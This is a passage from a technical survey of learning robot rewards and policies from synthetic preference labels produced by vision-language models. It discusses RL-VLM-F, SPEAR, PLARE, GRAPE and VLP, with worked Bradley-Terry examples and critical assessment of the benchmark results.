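| Corrected with overall scores only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Corrected with both | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |

Successes rose from three out of five to five out of five for apples, and from four to five for potatoes. If the corrections made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 22% of the time for apples and 50% for potatoes. The mean scores are more convincing, particularly for apples, where the score nearly doubled. Oddly, either kind of label alone left the arm no better than imitation, and usually worse. Lin and colleagues say apples are difficult because the skin is slippery and the acceptable range of thickness is narrow, so a slightly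 wrong policy fails outright.

People usually find it harder to give consistent scores than consistent comparisons, but Lin and colleagues got usable scores from about 150 to 200 strokes in the peeling study, probably because each number on the scale has a concrete description and the same person did all the scoring. Reliable ratings also provide more information than the same number of comparisons, since 200 scored strokes imply up to 19,900 pairwise comparisons, minus the ties. Lin and colleagues suggest rewards based on rankings as a next step. Because there was only one judge, it is unclear whether a second expert would agree that a long, thick peel is worse than a medium, thin one. The designers also set the reward table and weights by hand for each kind of produce, which is some of the work that learning from preferences was supposed to remove.

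## A vision-language model as the judge: RL-VLM-F and its successors

A script could supply PEBBLE's tens of thousands of answers only because it could read the simulator's built-in reward function. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input, needs only pictures of the scene and a written goal such as "to open the drawer". *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built a complete training method around a VLM judge, and most later work on synthetic preferences for robots changes one part of that method.

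### Describing first, then choosing

Wang and colleagues shorten each segment to a single image. As the robot practises, the program draws random pairs from all the images recorded so far and questions the VLM about each pair in two stages. The first prompt asks what each image shows and whether the two differ in achieving the goal, and the VLM writes a free-form answer. The second prompt repeats the questions and that answer, then asks for one number: 0 if the first image achieves the goal better, 1 if the second does, and −1 if the answer is inconclusive or describes no difference. Only the goal in the prompts changes from task to task.

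The program discards pairs labeled −1. The prompt uses that label for both "no difference" and "unsure", so the program can't give the "no difference" pairs a soft label of 0.5 and discard only the unsure ones.

The remaining labels train a reward model through the Bradley-Terry loss. Each segment is a single image, so there are no rewards to sum and the formula becomes P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( r(1) − r(2) ). Each label therefore bears on one moment per segment, whereas a label on a clip pushes the rewards of all its steps equally. The drawback is that the reward depends only on how the scene looks, so a short path and a clumsy one that reach the same scene get the same reward there. A reward that rises with progress still favours speed to some extent, because a robot that reaches the goal early collects the high reward for more steps.

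Everything else comes from PEBBLE, including the relabelling of old experience. The reward model takes camera images as input, but the policy takes exact positions from the simulator, so these experiments don't show a robot acting on its own camera images.

### Seven simulated tasks in 2024

The tests covered balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-World arm tasks (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole) and three tasks with soft or liquid materials (folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, moving a glass of water without spilling). Wang and colleagues used Gemini-Pro as the VLM for every task except cloth folding, where it performed poorly and they used GPT-4V instead. Each Meta-World task was allowed up to 20,000 comparisons, but GPT-4V's usage quota limited cloth folding to 500.

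The method did better on all seven tasks than every alternative that also needs only a goal and images. Some of these alternatives compute the reward as the similarity between an image and the goal text, using CLIP or a related model trained to match pictures with captions. The CLIP and BLIP-2 versions solved only the pole task. Another alternative has the same VLM score images from 0 to 1 and trains the reward model to reproduce the scores. On the drawer task this reward stayed at zero, probably because the VLM scored nearly every early image 0 and the network learned to always output 0. A comparison can still separate a closed drawer from a slightly open one when both would score 0. Comparisons have the same advantage over absolute scores when the judges are human.

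The team also trained on labels that a script computed from the true reward. The VLM's labels worked as well or better on all but the cloth task, or six of the seven tasks. They worked better on the cube task, which the team attributes to the benchmark's reward including a term for grasping the cube, though the robot can sweep it into a hole without grasping it.

Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true reward, sorting the pairs by how far apart the two images were in task progress. On every task the VLM gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. As the difference in progress grew, accuracy rose and the share of "no preference" answers fell, most clearly for the pole, the drawer and the ball. The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that errors are concentrated on close pairs, so a VLM may fit it better than the erring teacher in *B-Pref*, whose error rate was 10% on every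 pair.

The learned reward was far from smooth, though. It had many small dips along a perfect attempt, and on the cube task it did not peak where progress was greatest. The set-up also avoided some of the difficulties of a real scene. In the Meta-World images, the simulator made the robot transparent, the camera pointed at the target object, and the gripper started close to it. For real images, Wang and colleagues suggest erasing the robot with inpainting software. The results date from early 2024 and depend on the judge as much as on the method. Replacing Gemini-Pro with GPT-4V alone substantially improved performance on the cloth task.

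### Pairs the judge can tell apart

When pairs are chosen at random, the judge spends much of its time on comparisons that produce no preference. *SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran RL-VLM-F on the drawer task with an open VLM, InternVL3-78B. The VLM returned no preference for 55.5% of the pairs and took about 30 seconds per comparison, while the human contractors of 2017 needed 3 to 5 seconds.

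They then measured when VLMs answer and when they are right. Five open VLMs compared frames taken from a single recorded demonstration of a task, with a prompt that told them to be cautious. The averages over the tasks were:

| Frames between the two images | No preference | Correct, among answered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
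| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

An answer that is right 61.5% of the time provides at most 0.04 bits of information. Since three quarters of the closest pairs get no answer, asking about one of them yields about 0.01 bits on average, compared with 0.7 bits for the most distant pairs. The test is easier than real use in one respect, because frames from one good demonstration differ mainly in how far the task has advanced. The last row is also based on only two tasks.

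SPEAR trains a small network to predict whether the VLM will answer when asked about a pair of images. The network's inputs come from the VLM's own image encoder and measure how much the two images differ, both overall and patch by patch. It trains on the pairs already asked, labelled by whether the VLM answered, and keeps training as the robot's behaviour changes. SPEAR multiplies the predicted chance of an answer by the information gain, which earlier work used to choose questions for people. A pair that would yield 0.8 bits but has a 20% chance of an answer scores 0.16, while one that would yield 0.4 bits with a 90% chance scores 0.36, so SPEAR asks about the second. A further step keeps the chosen pairs varied.

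The network predicts whether the VLM will answer, not whether the answer will be correct. The two rise together in the table, so using the first as a substitute for the second seems reasonable, but it doesn't protect against a VLM that answers confidently and wrongly. Wu and colleagues found two such errors with the RL-VLM-F prompt. The VLM tended to prefer an image because of its position in the prompt, often the later one, and it sometimes attributed features of one image to the other. Their own prompt therefore has the VLM describe each image separately before comparing them.

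On the drawer task, SPEAR reached a 30% success rate after 960 comparisons and 9.1 hours, while RL-VLM-F took 1,640 comparisons and 13.6 hours. Excluding blank answers, SPEAR used 676 comparisons and RL-VLM-F used 729. SPEAR therefore needed fewer comparisons almost entirely because it asked fewer questions that got no answer, and each usable label was only slightly more useful.

SPEAR's other addition deals with the start of training, when the robot moves at random and neither image in a pair shows any progress. PEBBLE handled this by rewarding unfamiliar states, which makes the clips differ but not necessarily in ways that matter for the task. SPEAR instead has a VLM write a temporary reward as a short program, which may use only distances that a real robot could measure, such as the one from the gripper to the drawer handle. Once the robot stops improving on this reward, training switches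 to the reward learned from comparisons, which the system has been fitting in the meantime. After the switch, the robot alternates between following its policy and moving at random, and the random stretches become rarer over time.

Averaged over six Meta-World tasks, the final success rates were 88.9% for SPEAR, 65.1% for RL-VLM-F, 63.4% for a reward program written by a language model and used throughout training, and 51.4% for PEBBLE with a scripted teacher. SPEAR's largest gains over RL-VLM-F were on opening the drawer (86.4% against 33.9%) and pressing a button from above (67.0% against 17.9%). The budget explains part of the gap. Every method got 40 comparisons per 10,000 steps, or about 4,000 over a million steps. Wang and colleagues had allowed 20,000, and PEBBLE's own test on the drawer used 25,000 or more. These results show which method does best with few comparisons, but not that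 a perfect teacher is worse than a VLM.

To measure the effect of each selection criterion, Wu and colleagues replaced the VLM with a program that leaves pairs unanswered and makes mistakes at rates fitted to the five VLMs. On the drawer task, the success rate was 14.0% with random pairs, 21.0% with pairs chosen for uncertainty alone, 69.7% with pairs chosen for answerability alone, and 80.7% with both criteria. The last two figures vary by 24 and 13 points between runs, so the benefit of adding uncertainty is less certain than that of answerability. The program also assumes that pairs are hard to judge visually when their true rewards are similar, which would be wrong when, for example, the gripper hides the drawer.

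SPEAR also ran on a real two-armed robot, a Mobile ALOHA, which used one arm to learn to open a drawer, open a window and push a ball. Training converged after 12,600 to 18,200 steps and 500 to 720 comparisons per task, but the paper gives no success rates for these runs. At about one second per step, learning the drawer task took roughly five hours of robot motion. Someone also had to reset the drawer by hand after each of about 360 episodes, so training still required considerable human work even with an automated judge.

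### Motion that a single frame hides

SPEAR avoids near-identical images, but some of them come from attempts that differ in important ways. *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) projects the gripper's position at each step onto the camera's image and draws the path over the final frame, in a colour that runs from bright yellow at the start to dark at the end. If two attempts both end with the cube beside the hole, the lines show which one went there directly. GPT-4o then compares the two annotated frames using RL-VLM-F's two-stage prompt.

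The gain was largest on pairs with nearly identical end states, where the share of correct labels rose from 68% to 84%, measured against the simulator's reward. Drawing the path requires a calibrated camera, and the drawing shows only the gripper's route, not how hard the gripper pressed or whether the object slipped. Singh and colleagues note that showing the VLM extra images from along the way would take many more queries, and that using several camera views might reduce that number.

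They also added a term to the loss, equal to −λ times the total learned reward of the current policy's attempts, where λ is a weight. The stated aim is to keep the reward model from drifting away from what the robot can do. As written, though, the term lowers the loss whenever the model scores those attempts higher, whether or not they succeed. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry predictions, so the network can reduce the term by raising all its rewards together. In a separate test with a scripted teacher, the term raised returns on simulated walking tasks by 20–30%, so it can help, but the paper's explanation of why is not convincing.

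With both changes, success on three Meta-World tasks (the drawer, the ball and the cube) rose from below 50% to about 80%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the drawings from that of the extra term. The reported 27% gain in episode reward is harder to interpret, because the paper defines episode reward as the sum of the learned reward, which differs between methods.

### People for the doubtful pairs

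In *Preference VLM* (2025), Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues choose a judge that needs less compute, and they expect it to be wrong often. They use LIV, a CLIP-type model trained for robotics, to measure how similar each frame is to the goal text. They then add up the similarities over each 50-step segment and label the segment with the higher total as preferred.

The reward model itself then helps to find the bad labels. For each pair the program calculates how improbable the VLM's label is according to the current reward model, which for a plain label is the same number as the Bradley-Terry loss:

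- If the loss is low, the program keeps the label.
- If the loss is above 6.9, the program reverses the label. At that level the reward model gives the VLM's answer a probability below one in a thousand.
- If the loss lies in between, the pair is doubtful, and the program sends a random selection of such pairs to people, up to a fixed budget.

The human labels also improve the judge. LIV's weights stay fixed, but two small added layers learn from the labels and from a side task, predicting the robot's action from the images before and after it. Without the side task, success rose at first and then fell as the robot's behaviour moved away from the behaviour people had labelled.

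On five Meta-World tasks, 1,000 human labels gave about the same success as PEBBLE with 2,000. At 3 to 5 seconds per answer, that cuts labeling time from roughly two or three hours to about one. 500 labels were enough when the adapted judge moved to a related task, from closing a door to closing a drawer or from closing a window to opening it. The paper does not specify whether the "human" labels came from people or from a script, as in PEBBLE's own benchmark tests. If they came from a script, the result would show the value of correct labels, but not how well people label the doubtful pairs, which are probably harder for them too.

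LIV's labels alone failed to teach any of the tasks, and filtering them without human labels didn't help. If the first labels are bad, the reward model learns their errors, and filtering with it then keeps new labels that contain the same errors. Wang and colleagues succeeded without human labels, but their judge was a VLM that could describe and compare two images. In their own tests, similarity scores also failed on the arm tasks. The need for human labels therefore seems to depend on the judge.

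### Leaving out the reward model

All these methods train a reward model on the labels and then a policy on the reward model. A rival approach trains the policy on the labels directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derive it from the Bradley-Terry formula in a few lines. They begin with the regret version, in which people compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Write A(s, a) for the advantage of action a in state s, the negative of the regret. It measures how much worse the action is than acting as the best policy would. Leaving out the discounting of later steps, the formula is

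P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( Σ A over clip 1 − Σ A over clip 2 )

Now suppose the robot's aim includes a bonus for varied actions, with weight α, as in the reinforcement learning algorithm that PEBBLE uses. A known result then connects the best policy π to the advantage:

π(a | s) = exp( A(s, a) / α ), and therefore A(s, a) = α · log π(a | s)

Putting this into the formula removes the advantage:

P(1 ≻ 2) = σ( α · [ Σ log π(a | s) over clip 1 − Σ log π(a | s) over clip 2 ] )

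The policy's log-probability for each recorded action replaces the reward. The cross-entropy loss is unchanged, but minimising it now trains the policy directly.

Suppose an arm picks from a few discrete actions and α is 1. The current policy gives the three actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and those in the rejected clip 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The products are 0.1 for the preferred clip and 0.2 for the rejected one. The model's probability for the teacher's answer is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or 33%, and the loss is 1.10. If training raises the 0.4 to 0.8, the preferred clip's product becomes 0.2, the probability rises to 50% and the loss falls to 0.69.

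This also fixes the free constant in the Bradley-Terry scores. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy can't raise all of them together. Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from a teacher who follows the regret formula, the method finds the best policy. On Meta-World tasks with camera images, it matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times faster with a quarter of the parameters.

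With a limited set of clips, however, many policies reach the same loss, including some that put much of their probability on actions that appear in no clip. Such a policy can take the robot into situations the data don't cover. One remedy is to multiply the rejected clip's sum by a factor λ below 1. The loss then also falls when the actions of both clips become more probable, which keeps the policy near recorded behaviour.

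### PLARE: contrastive learning from VLM labels

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines this loss with a VLM teacher in a method called PLARE. The robot learns without practising, from 2,500 recorded attempts per Meta-World task, about half of them successful. Gemini compares 10,000 pairs of segments and sees the first, middle and last frame of each segment, which is another way to address the problem of hidden motion. The comparisons took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair.

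| Success rate | Drawer Open | Sweep Into | Plate Slide | Door Open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating all recorded attempts | 61.5% | 49.3% | 39.1% | 57.5% | 51.9% |
| RL-VLM-F, same VLM labels | 67.4% | 65.1% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% |
| PLARE | 84.9% | 65.5% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 70.0% |
| Contrastive learning, true labels | 87.0% | 84.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |

The VLM labelled 69% to 81% of the pairs correctly, depending on the task. At 70% accuracy, each answer contains at most 0.12 bits, so the 10,000 comparisons contain about as much information as 1,200 error-free ones, and only if the errors are random. A VLM may well repeat its errors on images that look alike, and more questions would not average out those errors. Label noise hurt some tasks much more than others. With about 70% of labels correct on all three tasks, PLARE came within about 2 points of the result with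 true labels on the drawer but fell 14 to 19 points short on the door and the cube.

Luu and colleagues reduce the effect of wrong labels with dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Their main results use the best dropout setting for each task, which slightly favours PLARE. With a single setting for all four tasks, PLARE averages 68.7%, still clearly above RL-VLM-F. RL-VLM-F was also at a disadvantage because it usually learns while the robot practises, and Luu and colleagues acknowledge that its reward model would need more tuning to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

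On a real Sawyer arm, PLARE used 100 recorded attempts and 1,000 comparisons to learn to lift a banana from a plate and to open a drawer. It had the highest success rate on both tasks, while a CLIP-based reward failed completely. Each method had only ten trials, so small differences could be due to chance.

### GRAPE: ranking whole attempts

*Contrastive Preference Learning* trains small policies. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar loss to OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its loss is derived from a different aim, raising the reward while staying close to a reference policy that imitates demonstrations. Under that aim, an attempt's score equals β · log( π / π_ref ) plus a constant, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and the reference policy give to the whole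 attempt, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. The constant cancels when both attempts start from the same state with the same instruction. Training therefore raises the probability of a preferred attempt relative to the reference policy and lowers that of a rejected one.

The preferences come from ranking the policy's many attempts at each task. A program scores each attempt with a weighted sum of three terms. The first is a cost computed from keypoints. A VLM splits the task into stages, a vision model called DINOv2 proposes points to track in each stage, and a language model writes a cost function on those points to suit the chosen aim, such as safety. The other two terms are the log probability the policy assigns to the attempt and whether the attempt succeeded. The program pairs the best few attempts with the worst few, trains on the pairs, and repeats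 with new attempts.

The method's description calls the keypoints "key spatial points" and doesn't specify whether they have 3D coordinates or only positions in the image. This matters for a cost function such as the distance between the gripper and an obstacle, which can be zero in a single image even when one is far behind the other.

On 30 real-robot tasks, GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of attempts, compared with 32.3% for the same model trained by imitation alone and 39.3% for a version that learned preferences at single steps instead of whole attempts. Cost functions written for safety reduced collisions by 37.4% in relative terms, and those written for efficiency made attempts 11.2% shorter. These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the keypoints, since the success flag alone would rank most successful attempts above most failures.

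### What a policy loses without a reward

Dropping the reward model removes a network and a stage of training in which errors can build up. Luu and colleagues argue that errors in the reward pass into the network that estimates future reward and from there into the policy, and their results with identical labels are consistent with this. PLARE trained in 0.4 hours and RL-VLM-F in 1.3, but both first needed the ten hours of questions to the vision-language model, so dropping the reward model saved little of the total time.

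The approach also interprets a label differently. Suppose one clip starts with the drawer nearly open and the arm idle, and another starts with the drawer closed and shows the arm reaching for the handle. A VLM asked which clip better achieves the goal may well choose the first. A reward model correctly learns from this label that an open drawer is good. Contrastive preference learning treats the label as a judgment of the actions, so it makes idling more probable. GRAPE avoids the problem by comparing attempts from the same starting state, but PLARE draws its segments at random.

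The main drawback of training a policy directly on comparisons is that it leaves no reward model to reuse. If the robot tries a grip that appears in no recording, a reward model can score it, perhaps badly, and the robot can learn from the attempt. PEBBLE's relabelling relies on this. A reward model that reads images could also train a different policy, or even a different arm if the arm's appearance doesn't matter much. Without a reward model, new behaviour needs new labels.

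That may be a fair trade for a fixed set of recordings and one policy, the setting in which PLARE did better. A robot that must keep practising needs a way to judge its new attempts. GRAPE judges them with its keypoint costs and success flag, which amount to a reward function that a language model and the designers wrote, and it uses comparisons only as the last step before training.

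## A preference model that reads the instruction: VLP

A reward model fitted to comparisons for one task is of little use for another. If the teacher compared attempts at opening a drawer, the model learns to score an open drawer highly, even when someone wants the drawer closed. Every new task therefore needs new labels. The VLM judge of Wang and colleagues does the labeling in place of people, but it still has to label new comparisons for every task.

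*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trains one preference model for many tasks. Given two videos and an instruction, the model predicts which video suits the instruction better, so the same two videos can get opposite labels under different instructions. Its training labels follow from how the videos were made, so nobody has to compare them. The trained model then labels comparisons for tasks that were not in its training data, and a standard method uses those labels to train a policy.

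### Labels from the way the data were made

The videos come from the 50 tasks of Meta-World, each of which has a script that solves it. Liu and colleagues recorded 32 videos of each task at each of three skill levels, 4,800 in all. In the expert videos, the script finishes the task with slightly disturbed movements. In the medium videos, the movements are rougher and the script stops after half of the task's stages, so in the drawer task it grasps the handle but never pulls. In the random videos, the arm moves at random. GPT-4V wrote 40 alternative wordings of each task's instruction.

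The team then defines three kinds of preference:

- **Intra-task preference:** the videos and the instruction all belong to one task. Under "open the drawer", a video in which the drawer opens beats one in which the arm stops at the handle, and both beat a random one.
- **Inter-language preference:** both videos belong to one task and the instruction to another. Under "press the button", two drawer videos tie, however well either one opens the drawer. The soft label is 0.5.
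- **Inter-video preference:** the videos come from two tasks and the instruction fits one of them. Under "open the drawer", any drawer-opening video beats any button-pressing video. Even an arm moving at random near the drawer beats an expert press of the button.

A program can assign all these labels if it knows each video's task and level, so the 2025 preprint by Liu and colleagues describes the dataset as made "without human annotations". The published abstract claims only that one round of data collection per domain replaces annotation for every task. This is fairer because someone had to write a script for each task, and the medium videos rely on a simulator signal that shows when the gripper is near the object, neither of which a real robot has.

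### One score per video

VLP samples eight frames from each video. CLIP's image encoder turns the frames into lists of numbers, one list per image patch, and its text encoder does the same for the words of the instruction. Both encoders stay frozen. A small trainable network then relates patches to words in both directions, averages the results, and outputs a single score f(v | l) for video v under instruction l. Training took about six hours on one graphics card.

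Although the task is to compare two videos, the network never looks at both together. Liu and colleagues decided against that because of the computing cost. They score each video separately and apply the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(v₁ ≻ v₂ | l) = σ( f(v₁ | l) − f(v₂ | l) )

VLP is a Bradley-Terry model whose score depends on the instruction. For any one instruction, its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers video A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The score covers the whole video instead of adding up rewards for single steps, so it doesn't show which moments were good. A second model therefore has to learn the step-by-step reward from VLP's preference labels.

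Each training example has two videos of one task, a video of another task, and an instruction for each task. With CE for the cross-entropy loss, the total is

loss = CE(intra-task) + 0.1 · CE(inter-language) + 0.5 · [ CE(first video against the other task's) + CE(second video against the other task's) ]

Suppose the instruction is "open the drawer", and the current scores are 2 for an expert drawer video, 0 for a random drawer video and 1 for an expert button press. The intra-task comparison pushes the expert drawer video up by 0.12 and the random one down by 0.12. The comparisons with the button press push both drawer videos up, the expert one by 0.13 and the random one by 0.37. The random one gets the larger push because its score is below the button press's when it should be above. In total, both drawer videos rise by about 0.25 and the button press falls by 0.5. The comparisons across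 tasks therefore cancel nearly all of the separation that the intra-task comparison would have added between the expert and random drawer videos.

The loss also never compares one video's scores under two instructions. Adding a constant to every score under "press the button" doesn't change any predicted preference, so a score of 3 under one instruction and 1 under another doesn't mean that the video suits the first better. VLP can rank videos for an instruction, but it isn't trained to detect when none of them shows the task.

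### Accuracy on new tasks and new wordings

Liu and colleagues trained VLP on 45 Meta-World tasks and tested it on the other five: pressing a button, closing a door, closing a drawer, closing a faucet and opening a window. VLP's labels agreed with labels computed from the simulator's reward in 97.4% of pairs, and in at least 93% on every task. Seven alternatives derived labels from the scores of pretrained vision models. The best of them, R3M, reached 85.0%, and CLIP reached 57.4%. On a second set of five held-out tasks, VLP averaged 97.0%. On another benchmark, ManiSkill2, it trained on eight tasks and labelled 97.9% of pairs correctly on three others.

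These figures are high partly because the test was easy. The team sorted each task's recordings into two clusters and formed each pair by taking one clip from each cluster, so the two clips should usually look different. This mostly avoids near-identical images, on which VLM judges do worst. The new tasks also resemble training tasks. For example, the training data included opening a drawer, though not closing one, in the same simulator with the same arm.

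New wordings had little effect. Accuracy on pairs from the same task was 95.8% with short phrases such as "close door" and 97.0% with longer descriptions. Accuracy on pairs from two different tasks was 90.5% with short phrases and 91.9% with longer descriptions, against 91.7% with the original wordings. The authors think short phrases did slightly worse because they carry too little information about the task.

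In a more revealing test, the instruction named the wrong colour, for example a green button when the button was red. Accuracy was still 97.0% within tasks and 91.8% across tasks, almost the same as with the right colour. Liu and colleagues count this as strong generalisation, but it could equally mean that the model ignores colour words. That does no harm in a scene with one button, but when a red and a green button are on the same table, only the colour distinguishes the right action from the wrong one.

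The VLP paper also reports results with different loss weights. Without the inter-video term, intra-task accuracy hardly changed (96.2%), while accuracy on pairs from two tasks dropped from 91.7% to 63.0%. Comparisons within a task therefore teach the model to recognise competent movement, and it learns to use the instruction mainly from comparisons between tasks. The weight on ties should stay small, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut intra-task accuracy to 85.8%.

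### Policies trained on the labels

VLP labelled 100 pairs of clips for each of the five test tasks. Using these labels, three existing methods learned a policy from recorded data alone. P-IQL first fits a reward model. IPL skips that step and fits its estimate of future reward directly to the preferences. CPL, the contrastive preference learning of Hejna and colleagues, also does without a reward model. The table gives average success over the five tasks, with five runs each.

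| Method | Labels from the simulator's reward | Labels from VLP |
|---|---|---|
| P-IQL | 62.9% | 71.0% |
| IPL | 55.2% | 57.5% |
| CPL | 78.0% | 83.8% |

VLP's labels did at least as well as the simulator's on average, however the policy used them. The evidence that they were better is weaker. On the door and the faucet, the two sets of labels were identical, and so were the results. On the button, they differed on only 7 of 100 pairs, yet P-IQL's success rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. One explanation suggested in the paper is that the simulator's reward describes some goals poorly. That may be right, but such a large increase from seven labels also suggests that training is sensitive to small changes.

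When the pretrained vision models supplied the labels for P-IQL instead, average success ranged from 42.2% to 60.4%, below VLP's 71.0%. RL-VLM-F, the obvious rival, was not among the baselines. The average also hides an odd result on the faucet:

| Source of labels, faucet task | Correct labels | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| VLP | 100% | 51.1% |
| R3M | 98% | 58.0% |
| LIV | 97% | 62.3% |
| RoboCLIP | 63% | 62.1% |
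| CLIP | 38% | 60.2% |

Labels that were wrong most of the time produced a policy at least as good as perfect labels did. Since results varied by 5 to 10 points between runs, the safest reading is that label quality made no visible difference on this task, perhaps because the recordings determined what the policy could learn. Label quality seems to matter more on the window task, where VLP reached 69.7% and the next best label source reached 50.2%. The policy results are therefore weaker evidence for VLP than its label accuracy is.

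### When another task's video is not worse

VLP's central assumption is that a video of another task follows an instruction less well than any video of the instructed task. This is usually true, but it can fail when two tasks are similar. Meta-World, for example, has one task for pressing a button and another for pressing a button from above. Given the instruction "press the button", VLP's rule prefers a video of an arm waving at random in the first task's scene to a video of an arm competently pressing the button from above in the second.

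Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *CounterAlign* when they pair a successful action with an instruction from another recording. Two instructions can share valid actions, since reaching for the handle is right for both opening and closing a drawer, and they argue that treating every swapped pair as wrong would distort the reward. They therefore choose replacement instructions that are neither too similar to the original nor too different, a filter that VLP lacks. When they swap both the instruction and the action, they leave the pair unlabelled and use a training method that allows for some unlabelled pairs being correct. *RoboReward* (2026) uses partial credit instead of all-or-nothing labels. For a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot, an instruction to place the pepper on the shelf gets partial credit because the robot did move the pepper, and an instruction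 to clean the pot gets none.

Most Meta-World tasks put different objects on the table, so a network can prefer a drawer video to a button video under "open the drawer" just by finding the drawer. It needs to understand the action only when two tasks share an object, and the choice of test tasks removed several such cases from training. In training, the model never had to tell opening a drawer from closing one, because closing was a test task. The five test tasks also involve five different objects, so if the rival videos in the test came from the other four tasks, object recognition alone could explain much of the 91.7%.

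*CriticHack* (2026) suggests how this can go wrong in a different model. Luo, Xu and colleagues used Robometer, a pretrained model that rates robot videos against an instruction, to rescore videos of a robot told to open the middle of three drawers. Successful attempts scored 0.68 on average. The same videos scored 0.01 when the instruction was changed to "pick up the cup", but 0.75 when it was changed to "open the top drawer", which is higher than with the right instruction. Luo and colleagues conclude that the model needs training data that show the same action on a different object. VLP chooses other tasks at random, which rarely produces such pairs.

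### Careless attempts at the right task

Comparisons between tasks give VLP no information about how well the robot performed the instructed task, because any video of that task wins, whether expert or random. VLP learns about execution only from the intra-task labels, which have three levels (expert, medium and random). A script that scrapes the drawer along its frame and one that opens it smoothly are both labeled expert. The medium videos all fail by stopping early, while a real robot may slip off the handle, pull too hard, or knock something over.

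Other reward models trained on swapped instructions add separate examples of poor execution. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains its model to report zero progress for videos of other tasks, which gives it the fixed reference point that VLP lacks. It also plays part of a successful video backwards, so that an arm that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it, and the model learns to lower its estimate of progress. *RoboReward* cuts successful videos short at several points while keeping the instruction. *RynnValue* (2026) pairs 10% of its training samples with an instruction from a different video and trains its model to answer "Match: No" for them.

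*ProgressCompass* (2026) shows, in a small test of 15 cases, that rejecting the wrong task and noticing an unfinished one are separate skills. The test asks models to estimate progress on a scale up to 100. TOPReward was off by 32.5 points on average when the instruction came from an unrelated domain, and by 50.3 when the video stopped before the task was complete. VLAC had an average error of zero on the unrelated instructions, but not because it recognised the mismatch. Even with the correct instruction, its estimate ended at −63.8, so it failed to register progress.

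### Self-Labeled Preference Transfer

Even a perfect ranking of attempts doesn't specify how the user wants the job done. For example, a mug can be picked up correctly near the rim or near the base. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) want a policy whose instruction can include this choice. Like VLP, their method produces labels for a new task without annotators, but each label names a style, such as "grasp low", without ranking it above "grasp high". The method has no Bradley-Terry score or reward.

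The method works in two stages. In the first, a vision-language network trains on demonstrations of several source tasks, labelled by style. It learns to perform a task when the instruction ends with a phrase such as "Preference: grasp low", and to answer a question about a recording, such as "Did the robot grasp the object low or high?" In the second stage, the network is frozen and answers that question for every demonstration of a new task. Each answer is added to the demonstration's instruction, and a copy of the network trains as the policy on these labelled demonstrations.

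In simulation, Hong and colleagues tested five choices of style, including the height of the grasp and how widely the arm avoids an obstacle. The recogniser labelled 96.4% of the new demonstrations correctly. An off-the-shelf VLM got 51.8%, about chance, but unlike the recogniser, it didn't have the gripper's position. The policies followed the requested style in 83.8% of attempts, against 59.4% for a policy trained on the new task without style labels. Both completed the task about equally often. On a real arm, the method followed the request in 37 of 40 attempts and the alternative in 21 of 40. One of the two transfers was from air hockey to billiards, with direct and bank shots as the styles.

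In an ablation, the policy already followed the requested grasp height in 88% of attempts at the new task after the first stage. Further training on the new demonstrations reduced this to 50% without labels, no better than ignoring the request, and to 55% with random labels. The policy reached 90% with the recogniser's labels and 96% with true labels. The recogniser had made no mistakes on grasp height, so these two sets of labels were the same, and differences of about six points in these results are therefore probably noise. For placing an object in the centre or the corner, where the recogniser was right 90% of the time, the policy scored 15 points lower with its labels than with true ones. That gap is more likely to reflect the recogniser's errors.

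VLP gives the same label to two expert videos with different styles. Hong and colleagues' recogniser can tell the styles apart but must always choose one, so it still labels a demonstration "low" or "high" when the mug slips from the gripper. They suggest letting it abstain. The styles also come from a fixed list, whereas annotators in the work of Torne and colleagues name their own criteria. The new demonstrations must already contain every style the user may ask for.

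## Preferences along criteria named in words: Freeform Preference Learning

VLP rates all aspects of a robot's performance on one scale. People struggle with such a scale even when they can watch both attempts, as Torne and colleagues found when a robot arm had to move a slice of toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, the arm uses the spatula but drops the toast, while in another it keeps hold of the toast but picks it up with its bare gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. A label for the better attempt overall doesn't record whether the annotator put hygiene or careful handling first.

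*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that the Bradley-Terry model, fitted to such labels, ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the others. Suppose annotators decide by hygiene in 60% of comparisons and by handling in the other 40%. The spatula attempt then beats the finger attempt 60% of the time. Now add a third attempt that is the least hygienic and whose handling falls between the other two. The finger attempt is better than the third on both criteria and always beats it. The spatula attempt is better only on hygiene and beats it 60% of the time. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the finger attempt wins 70% of its comparisons and the spatula attempt wins 60%. The learned reward therefore puts the finger attempt first, although it loses to the spatula attempt in 60% of their direct comparisons.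 Without the third attempt, the learned reward would put the spatula attempt first.

### How mixed criteria produce cycles

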